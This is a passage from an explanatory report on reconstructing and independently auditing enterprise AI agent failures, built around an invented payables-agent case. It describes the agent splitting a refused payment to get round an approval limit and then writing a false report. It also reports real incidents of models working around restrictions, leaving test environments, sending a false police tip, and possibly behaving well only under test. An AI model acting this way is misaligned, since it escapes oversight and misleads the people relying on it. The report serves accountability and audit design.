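| Outside fraudster | Someone sent false bank details from an address imitating the supplier's | Mail server and the bank |

The weak check on bank details is probably the most important failure inside the companies. A call to the supplier on a number already on file would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did afterwards. A cumulative limit would have referred the €48,000 in payments to the financial controller for approval, but the controller might well have approved them because the account matched the altered supplier record. Without the false email, the split payments would still have gone against the purpose of the approval rule, but they would have reached the right supplier.

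Responsibility for the split is harder to divide between the vendor and the model developer. The invented reruns suggest that the vendor could have prevented most splits with a clearer refusal, and that another developer's model would have behaved much the same. If the other model had split the payment in only five of 100 runs, the finding against the original developer would be much stronger.

Such behaviour would not surprise a model developer. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude in the company's tests and internal use. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of these actions were forms of "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The vendor could also have anticipated this behaviour and tested for it.

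The agent wrote the false report after paying, so the report did not cause the loss. But it gave the employee a reason not to investigate that evening, which reduced the chance of recalling the money. These findings do not settle who has to pay, which depends on the contracts and liability rules.

### Stating what the evidence cannot settle

The manufacturer can establish what the agent did, but not everything that led to it. The bank or the police may identify the holder of the destination account, but someone else may have written the email. The investigator also cannot know the model's reasoning between the refusal and the first €24,000, because the vendor has at most a summary of it.

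Even an agent's full reasoning can be misleading. In its July account, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to operational failures, because its models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed based only on what they wrote. In the invented payment example, it is safer to find that the agent split the payment after a refusal than that it intended to deceive the controller.

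For each open question, the final report should name the missing record and who should have held it, as in "We cannot tell whether anyone else used the agent's credentials, because the platform had deleted its sign-in log".

### Finding the responsible step automatically

A person can read five tool calls in a few minutes, but a team of agents can produce thousands. Researchers have therefore tested whether an AI model can read the log of a failed task and identify the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred.

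Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains logs of failed multi-agent tasks, labeled with the agent that caused the failure and the step where it went wrong. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three early methods on the original logs.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 54.33% | 12.50% |
| Read it step by step | 35.20% | 25.51% |
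| Repeatedly narrow the search by half | 44.13% | 23.98% |

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent, and reading it step by step worked best for finding the error. No method found the correct step much more than a quarter of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Later research has focused on giving the model better evidence. One approach compresses or filters long logs, but *CoLFA* notes that this can remove details the model needs, such as a refused payment. Another approach lets the model retrieve original entries when it needs them, which preserves the details but requires the model to read more. *CoLFA* keeps a separate record for each step and links the steps through their content.

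*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) tested how well reviewers could identify the agent at fault after attacks on multi-agent systems. Reviewers who had only the records produced by the agents' communication protocols could see what the agents had advertised and exchanged, but could not trace the chain to the final harm. They were more accurate when the records also covered planning, the choice of recipients, the agents' outputs and a common trace across systems. The researchers conclude that a reliable finding has to link who had authority for the task, which route the message took, where an agent first acted on it with authority, and what verifiably happened as a result.

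The timeline of the invented payment contains all four. The employee had authorised a payment run, the false email went from the mailbox to the agent, the agent first acted on it by changing the supplier's record, and the bank confirmed where the money went.

Who&When assumes that one agent made one decisive error, which does not fit this case well. A program could reasonably select the change of bank details at 22:04:31 or the first €24,000 payment at 22:05:20. It would be less likely to select the missing cumulative limit, because that omission was not one of the agents' steps. Automatic attribution can help the investigator decide where to start reading, but a search confined to the agents' steps will tend to overlook the deployer's mistakes.

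### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for example when someone has copied it from the system into an email. Nian and colleagues developed implicit execution tracing for this situation. It hides a statistical signal in the text that reveals which agent wrote each part.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each agent has its own secret key, which the software combines with the preceding tokens to make some choices for the next token slightly more likely. Readers should not notice, but over a long passage the tokens favoured by that agent's key appear more often than they would by chance.

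An auditor who has all the keys can then score the text against each agent. For agent *a*, the score of a window of *w* tokens starting at position *t* is

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)]

where x_j(a) measures how well token *j* matches that agent's key. If one window scores 0.30 for the planning agent and 0.05 for the payment agent, the planning agent probably wrote it. The auditor slides the window through the text, looks for points where the lead over the other agents shifts, and assigns each stretch between them to the agent with the strongest signal.

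In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models guessing from the text alone got 19% to 32% right. The method beat existing watermarking methods, adapted to the same task, by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. The signal did not significantly reduce accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, although the researchers tested this only with a small, older model.

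It is much easier to identify which agent wrote a passage than which agent caused a failure. When the researchers removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs and used the signal to restore them, the three methods identified the responsible agent in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were intact. They found the decisive step in 4% to 15% of cases. Without the signal, the methods identified the right agent in at most 4.17% of cases, but this comparison overstates the signal's benefit because the methods have no names to choose from when the log contains none.

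The method also has to be in place before the dispute. It requires control over how the model chooses tokens, which an agent vendor using another company's model through an API usually lacks. It also depends on the agents cooperating, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. It could not have resolved the invented payment, because a payment order is little more than an amount and an account number, which is too short to carry a reliable signal. It would be more useful for a long report that several agents had written together.

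### Who detected and reconstructed real incidents

Most of the published cases come from AI developers' own tests. In these cases, the same company often trained the model, ran the agent and held the logs, which should make reconstruction easier than for the invented manufacturer.

Anthropic still took 72 days to notice the false police tip and another nine to tell the police. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes the police's criticism of the delay.

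Once the police knew what to look for, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. This independently confirmed the developer's log, much as the bank's record does for the invented payment. But the police could not have started the investigation, because none of them had seen the tip. Unlike a supplier who is missing money, the victims of many other agent errors may not notice anything.

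Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip and cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, worked around access restrictions or evaded limits on its tools. Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved and judges that the real-world impact was minimal. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means readers cannot check most of the cases against the organisations' own records.

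In another case, an outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, detected the problem. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this on 4 August 2026 and published its own further investigation in October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

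The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the possible explanations were improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. Which explanation is correct would matter to a manufacturer deciding whether to move its payables agent to a newer model, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test might still split a real payment.

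## Organising verification by an independent party

The hypothetical manufacturer has now investigated its own payment. The supplier might suspect that the findings favour the manufacturer, and the agent vendor might dispute its share of the blame. An independent verifier could check the findings for both. The manufacturer first has to decide what the verifier should examine, because having an agent "audited" could mean several things.

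### What a verifier can examine

| What the verifier examines | A claim it could check | What the answer leaves open in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model rarely works around restrictions | How it behaves with this vendor's instructions and refusal messages |
| The agent product | The agent stops when the payment tool refuses a call | Whether the manufacturer's limit covers whole invoices or single payments |
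| The deployer's controls | A person approves every payment above €25,000 | Whether anyone got round the control on a given night |
| Particular actions | Someone approved the payment of invoice 7731 | Whether the agent handled other invoices properly |

Suppose verifiers had examined the model, the product and the controls a month before the invented payment. One might have found that the model seldom works around restrictions, and another that the agent stops when a refusal message tells it to ask a person. An accountant would have found an approval for every individual payment above €25,000. All these findings could have been correct, and the agent could still have sent €48,000 to a stranger. Only a check of the payments would have exposed the loss, and verifiers could infer little from that check about the next month's payments.

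*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error to judge a whole system from one of its parts. The paper is about the companies that develop the most capable models, but the warning applies at least as strongly to a deployer, whose agent combines parts from several firms.

Existing forms of assurance also leave a gap at the level of the individual deployment. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), auditors and certifiers periodically review how an institution manages AI risk, while runtime controls decide whether a single action may proceed. The paper proposes a profile that would describe one deployment. A credential could then tie the running agent to that profile, so another company could confirm which agent it was dealing with.

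Any of these conclusions can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For the payables agent, those assumptions would include the model version, the standing instructions, the tools and the payment limit.

### The forms on offer

| Form | Who usually pays | What the verifier sees | What it concludes | Who may rely on it |
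|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Deployer | Whatever the deployer holds | Whether controls work, and what to fix | The board and management |
| SOC 2 or ISAE 3000 report | The company under review, often the vendor | Its controls and evidence of how they operated | An opinion against stated criteria | The readers the report specifies, often customers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certified company | Policies, risk assessments, records and staff | The company's system for managing AI meets the standard | Customers, as evidence about the company |
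| AIUC-1 certificate | Agent vendor | Documents, controls and technical test results | The agent in scope met the requirements | Buyers of that agent |
| Licensed verification organisation | Developer, under most proposals | Whatever its licence requires | The developer meets standards the state accepts | The state and, in some proposals, courts |
| Insurer | The insured company, through its premium | Application forms and sometimes tests | Whether to offer cover, and at what price | Mainly the insurer |
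| Regulator | Taxpayers or the industry | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whether the company broke the law | The public, subject to appeal |
| Incident investigation body | Taxpayers | Evidence it can compel | Causes and safety recommendations | The whole industry |

Internal auditors can see more than most outsiders and cost less. They can give the board early warning, but the supplier has little reason to accept their opinion, because the manufacturer employs them.

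A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, under rules from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, so it is much more useful to a deployer. Readers should check which controls the vendor expects its customers to operate. If the vendor's controls rely on customers phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details, the vendor can get a clean opinion even if the manufacturer never makes the calls. For a payables service, the manufacturer could also ask for a SOC 1 report, which covers controls that affect customers' financial statements.

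ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements, so an accountant could use it for a report on a deployer's agent controls. The accountant can provide one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive opinion, for example that the controls worked. Limited assurance requires less testing and leads to a statement that the accountant saw nothing to suggest the controls did not work.

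The AICPA has proposed updating its SOC 2 criteria to take account of AI. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft adds points on prompt manipulation, model monitoring and automated decisions, among others. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. An auditor may therefore have issued a clean SOC 2 report in 2026 without testing the agent.

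ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how a company manages AI: who is responsible, how it assesses risks, and how it corrects mistakes. The accounting firm Sensiba points out that the certification does not test whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba sells audits under the competing AIUC-1 scheme, but its description of the ISO standard is fair.

### AIUC-1 and the problem of one company doing everything

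The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for agents. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls and covers risks such as unauthorised agent actions. An outside firm audits the vendor once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

The scheme has spread quickly. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, added the certificates to its public registry. The standards company BSI offers the audit of operational controls, which covers governance, policies and processes, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In October the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. A month later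 BlackLine said it was the first agent-based platform for financial operations to hold the certificate, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). A company buying a payables agent could now reasonably ask for the certificate.

Zeltser identifies several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard does not define an agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

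AIUC's founders reply that a careless certificate would cost AIUC money, because it would have to cover the losses. This argument has some force, but it depends on what the policies cover. If a policy excluded payments to fraudsters, AIUC would pay nothing when a certified agent sent €48,000 to one. The manufacturer should ask for the policy's exclusions along with the certificate. As Zeltser advises, it should also check which model versions and data flows the audit covered and request the latest quarterly results.

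Insurers can also influence deployers directly. An insurer could offer the manufacturer a lower premium for telephoning suppliers about new bank details, and could send someone to check that it does. After a loss, however, the insurer may benefit from finding that the manufacturer broke the policy's conditions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, because otherwise companies cannot tell what they are covered for.

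### Licensing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which a government sets the required outcomes and licenses private organisations to check that companies achieve them. These organisations compete on method and price, and the government can withdraw a licence from one that is too lenient.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. An early version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. That defence would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. Injured people would have borne part of the losses when a certificate was wrong. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations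 Committee that year.

An earlier version of SB 53, the California law on frontier developers that passed in 2025, required yearly outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law makes large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but lets them decide how demanding those assessments are.

### What aviation does after an accident

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff but excludes their lawyers and anyone representing claimants. Parties to a damages suit cannot use the board's report as evidence, which makes companies more willing to be frank.

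There is no established equivalent for enterprise agents, but a similar body could find faults that recur across a product's customers. It would leave blame and compensation to others, so it would not settle the supplier's claim. An aviation-style inquiry into one missing payment would be far too expensive, so the body would need to collect short reports from many companies and investigate only the serious or recurring failures.

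### What governments and developers have agreed

Most current initiatives concern model developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and "morally binding" means nobody can enforce it in court.

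The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out those that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the technical controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

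Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance and was AIUC-1's first accredited auditor, so stricter rules on who qualifies could bring it business. The criticism is still sound, because two developers could meet the December deadline with audits of very different quality.

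Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the developer neither chooses nor hires them. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, which would limit what the Commission can do.

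The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is looser. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it has no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose lead author works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. They consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend level 2, which requires more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal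 for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI or sell certificates and insurance, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so the proposal partly describes a market for their own services.

None of these measures would require anyone to check the manufacturer's payment limit. Starting with developers makes sense, because there are few of them and one faulty model can affect many companies. But a deployer could still misread the result of a developer's audit. If an auditor approves a developer's safety controls in 2027, the manufacturer will know more about the model, but it won't have learned anything about its own approvals.

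### Who should choose and pay the verifier

In most of these forms, the company under review selects and pays the reviewer. The best evidence on how this can affect the result comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment there.

Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to a new system and keeping the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the regulator's partners assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year,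 auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating reading as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

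The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses. It also took place in one state, where auditing had become lax enough to leave a lot of room for improvement. An accounting firm with an international reputation has more to lose from a false report than a small environmental consultancy, but the firms that issued the inflated credit ratings also had strong reputations.

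The repeat measurements transfer best to enterprise agents. Whether a payment was approved is a fact, like the amount of dust in a chimney, and another person can check it against the bank and the approval system. This check is easier to repeat than an emissions measurement, since the record stays the same while a plant's emissions vary from day to day. The method works less well for an opinion such as "human oversight is adequate", because two competent verifiers could honestly disagree.

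Random assignment is harder to copy because Gujarat had a regulator that could impose it and punish plants that the audits exposed. Nobody has that authority over a private company's payables agent. An industry association, an insurer or a group of the vendor's customers could fill part of that role by collecting fees and assigning verifiers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, along with standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

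If none of these is available, the manufacturer can at least prevent the people under review from choosing the verifier. The board or the owners should appoint the verifier, agree on the fee in advance and pay it whatever the verifier concludes. An outside reviewer should repeat a few of the checks.

### Measuring independence on more than one scale

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that money is only part of the problem. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

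Suppose the manufacturer pays an outside firm to check the agent's log. The firm gets 2 for control, because it is a separate organisation but the manufacturer pays it. If people redo the important checks by hand, they share no technology with the agent, so the firm gets 3 on that measure. If the log is an ordinary one that the vendor could edit, the evidence gets 1, and so does the whole audit. Depositing the log's hashes with an outsider would raise the audit's grade to 2 and cost much less than hiring a more prestigious firm, which would not raise it.

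The scale for shared technology matters when the verifier uses AI. Say a model misses 30% of faults because of blind spots common to its whole family, and 20% of the remaining faults by chance. The probability that *k* reviewers from that family all miss a fault is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2ᵏ

In an example with invented percentages, one reviewer misses 44% of faults and two miss 33%. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spots never brings the figure below 30%. A single reviewer without those blind spots, but with the same 20% rate of chance misses, would miss fewer faults than any number of them. The formula assumes that reviewers with different technology fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this assumption is optimistic, since some faults are hard for every reviewer to find.

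They also calculate that a conventional internal audit, using a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from assumed values, such as a 90% share of common blind spots, and not from measurements in a real company. It therefore doesn't show how bad internal audits are, but it is a reason to ask a verifier which model it uses.

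A high grade also does not mean that the evidence is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitors public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases the reading had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. They therefore want each important record to include whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what was excluded and why. For the manufacturer, this might be "all payments from the main account between 1 January and 31 March, without payroll, which the agent cannot reach".

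### Access, trade secrets and personal data

The verifier should get the access it needs to answer its question. To decide whether someone approved the payment of invoice 7731, it needs the bank's record, the approval system and the agent's log for one run. To decide whether the product tends to split refused payments, it needs the standing instructions, the tool definitions and a test copy of the agent in which it can stage refusals. It rarely needs the model's internal parameters for either question. An auditor of a model developer might need them, and Brundage and colleagues also ask for access to training processes and staff interviews.

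If the vendor objects that its instructions are a trade secret, the verifier can read them on the vendor's premises, under a confidentiality agreement and without taking a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, and using AI to summarise or analyse what a company can't share directly. In a dispute, an AI summary prepared by the vendor is risky because it can omit the instruction that matters. The verifier should be able to choose a few of the originals and check the summary against them.

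To protect personal data, the manufacturer can replace names with codes, remove private messages and give the verifier the key to the codes only for disputed cases. The verifier should not take the whole log for convenience. The contract should require the verifier to delete its copies once the period for challenging its opinion has ended.

A signed attestation of the agent's model version and permissions would not disclose any invoices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that another company can use such a claim without having to trust the issuer. Anyone relying on a certificate, however, must trust whoever issued it.

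### Liability, rotation and publication

A supplier who relies on a wrong opinion may have no claim against the verifier. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender who had relied on their client's balance sheet, because the number of possible readers was unlimited. The House of Lords reached a similar decision on company auditors in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). The contract that appoints the verifier should therefore name the supplier as someone who may rely on the opinion.

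It should also base the limit on the verifier's liability on the amount in dispute. A verifier that is paid €3,600, with liability capped at that fee, has little to lose from a careless answer about €48,000. Unlimited liability would probably drive small firms away or produce opinions too hedged to use. A sensible compromise is to cap liability at the value of the disputed payments and back it with professional insurance.

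Verifiers can approve faulty work or reject correct work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) tested independent checks on software written by AI agents. The raw checks blocked correct programs, almost always because a test was invalid. The vendor should therefore see the draft findings and respond in writing. The verifier should correct factual errors, publish any remaining disagreement and decide the conclusion itself.

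Long relationships can make a verifier reluctant to upset a client. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of very large online platforms, bars an auditor after ten consecutive years. It also forbids fees that depend on the result, and bars firms that sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Agents change so fast that ten years is too long, but changing the firm every year would mean repeatedly paying a new one to learn the same things. The manufacturer could change the person responsible for the verification after three years and the firm after six.

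The manufacturer can publish a short statement giving the audit's scope and dates, the verifier's name, who paid for the audit, the conclusion and any serious unresolved finding. Publishing the full report would show fraudsters how the manufacturer's controls work, but publishing nothing would let a company advertise the audit while hiding its findings. The board should receive the full report, and the supplier should receive the answers that concern its own payment.

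### Cost, expertise, false comfort and leaks

Hiring an outside accountant for three days at an assumed €1,200 a day would cost €3,600, adding 30% to the invented vendor's €12,000 annual fee. If the check's only benefit were preventing a €48,000 loss, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of that loss by 7.5 percentage points to pay for itself. That is a large reduction for a company with a few careful suppliers, but a very small one for a company whose agent pays thousands of invoices. Desai also warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller developers.

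Customers of the same vendor can each pay less to check its product by sharing the cost. If 100 of them jointly paid €60,000 for a thorough test of how the agent handles refusals, each would pay €600. The customers would choose the tester, so the vendor would have no control over the tester. Some customers would wait for others to pay, so the vendor's contract could add the fee to every subscription and let a customer committee choose the tester.

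Scarce expertise seriously constrains audits of model developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation for auditors and partnerships between firms, because few organisations understand model evaluation, security and governance at once. The shortage matters less for a payables agent, because most of the work is ordinary accounting, comparing payments with approvals and getting statements from the bank. A specialist is needed for perhaps a day to stage refused payments and read the agent's log. Universities could repeat some checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

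The strongest objection to independent verification is that it can give false comfort. A regulator in Gujarat who believed the old audits would have ignored most of the plants that broke the limit, and would have done better with no audits and a healthy suspicion. A manufacturer that stops telephoning suppliers because its vendor holds a certificate could also end up worse off. A precise statement of scope and an expiry date help, but people skip such statements. A rule that no certificate replaces a check of the bank details or the approval is safer.

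Every copy of the log increases the risk of a leak, and a verifier with many clients is an attractive target for attackers. The verifier can avoid most of this risk by reading the records at the manufacturer's office, with passwords removed. The remaining risk is small compared with the risk from the agent itself, which already reads the mailbox every day.

### An arrangement for the payment agent

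For the hypothetical manufacturer, the cheapest independent check is one made before the payment. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that software should release an important action only after independent sources have signed the facts that justify it. In its example, an agent needs signed results from a test system, a code reviewer and a security scan before it can put new code into service. Each signature names the specific request and expires after a short time, so the agent cannot reuse it.

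For a payment, the facts would be that the account belongs to the supplier and that an approval covers the invoice's total. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of whether the payee's name matches the account number, although business customers can opt out for batches of payments. A mismatch produces only a warning, so the manufacturer should set its payment software to block any payment that triggers one. If the fraudster's account was in another name, this would probably have stopped both payments of €24,000. In case a fraudster's account name happens to match, the manufacturer should also confirm the account by calling the supplier on the number already on file.

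The owners would also appoint an outside accountant for up to three years, at a fixed fee. Once a year the accountant would:

- get the list of payments directly from the bank and compare it with the agent's log;
- choose a sample of payments and every change of bank details, without consulting the accounts-payable team;
- stage a payment above the limit and see what the agent does next;
- report to the owners, including anything the records could not settle.

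The vendor would supply its latest test results and either a Type 2 SOC report or an AIUC-1 certificate that names the product version the manufacturer uses. A substantial change to the model or the instructions would require a new staged refusal, which takes an hour and does not need the accountant.

Both sides need to accept a verifier before a dispute arises. The contracts with the vendor and the larger suppliers could list three firms, with one drawn by lot when either side requests verification. The parties would split the fee at first, then reallocate it according to the firm's report. The firm would get the log, the bank's record and the approval entries within five working days. It would answer each disputed question or state that the evidence is insufficient. A minimum disputed amount of perhaps €10,000 would exclude small disputes.

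### A heavier arrangement for an agent that decides on people

An agent that rejects job applicants needs more outside control, because the applicants did not choose it and often can't tell that something went wrong.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a rule of this kind that, unusually, applies to deployers. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares the selection rates of different groups. If a tool selects 40 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not forbid employers from using a tool with such a ratio.

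Few employers seem to have visibly complied with the law. In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The law also lets some employers rely on data pooled from other companies, which may have little bearing on their own settings.

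It would be better if the recruitment department did not choose the verifier. The works council or another staff body could choose from a list of accredited firms, and the employer could pay the fee into a separate account in advance. The employer should not commission the audit through its lawyers, because legal privilege could then keep the results from applicants, as it did with Workday's bias tests.

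Before launch, the verifier would send the agent pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name or an age. Suppose it sends 1,000 pairs that differ in age, and the agent treats both applicants alike in 920. In the other 80, it favours the younger applicant 60 times and the older one 20 times. If the agent had no age preference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. This method needs no sensitive data about real applicants, but it can miss bias that arises from real careers, such as a penalty for gaps in employment. The verifier should therefore also compare the outcomes of actual applicants, using coded records.

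The verifier would repeat the paired test every quarter and after any change of model, instructions or scoring threshold. The employer would commit in advance to suspend automatic rejections if the difference exceeded a set limit, so that nobody could negotiate the limit after seeing the result. The public summary would cover the employer's use of the agent as well as the vendor's product.

Rejected applicants should also be able to ask the verifier to examine their case, free of charge. The verifier would check which information the agent used, whether it was correct, and whether a person looked at the application before the rejection. If the information was wrong, the employer would have to reconsider the application, with a person making the decision. Reconsideration helps much less once someone else has the job, so the employer should send rejections early enough for it to happen before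 then.
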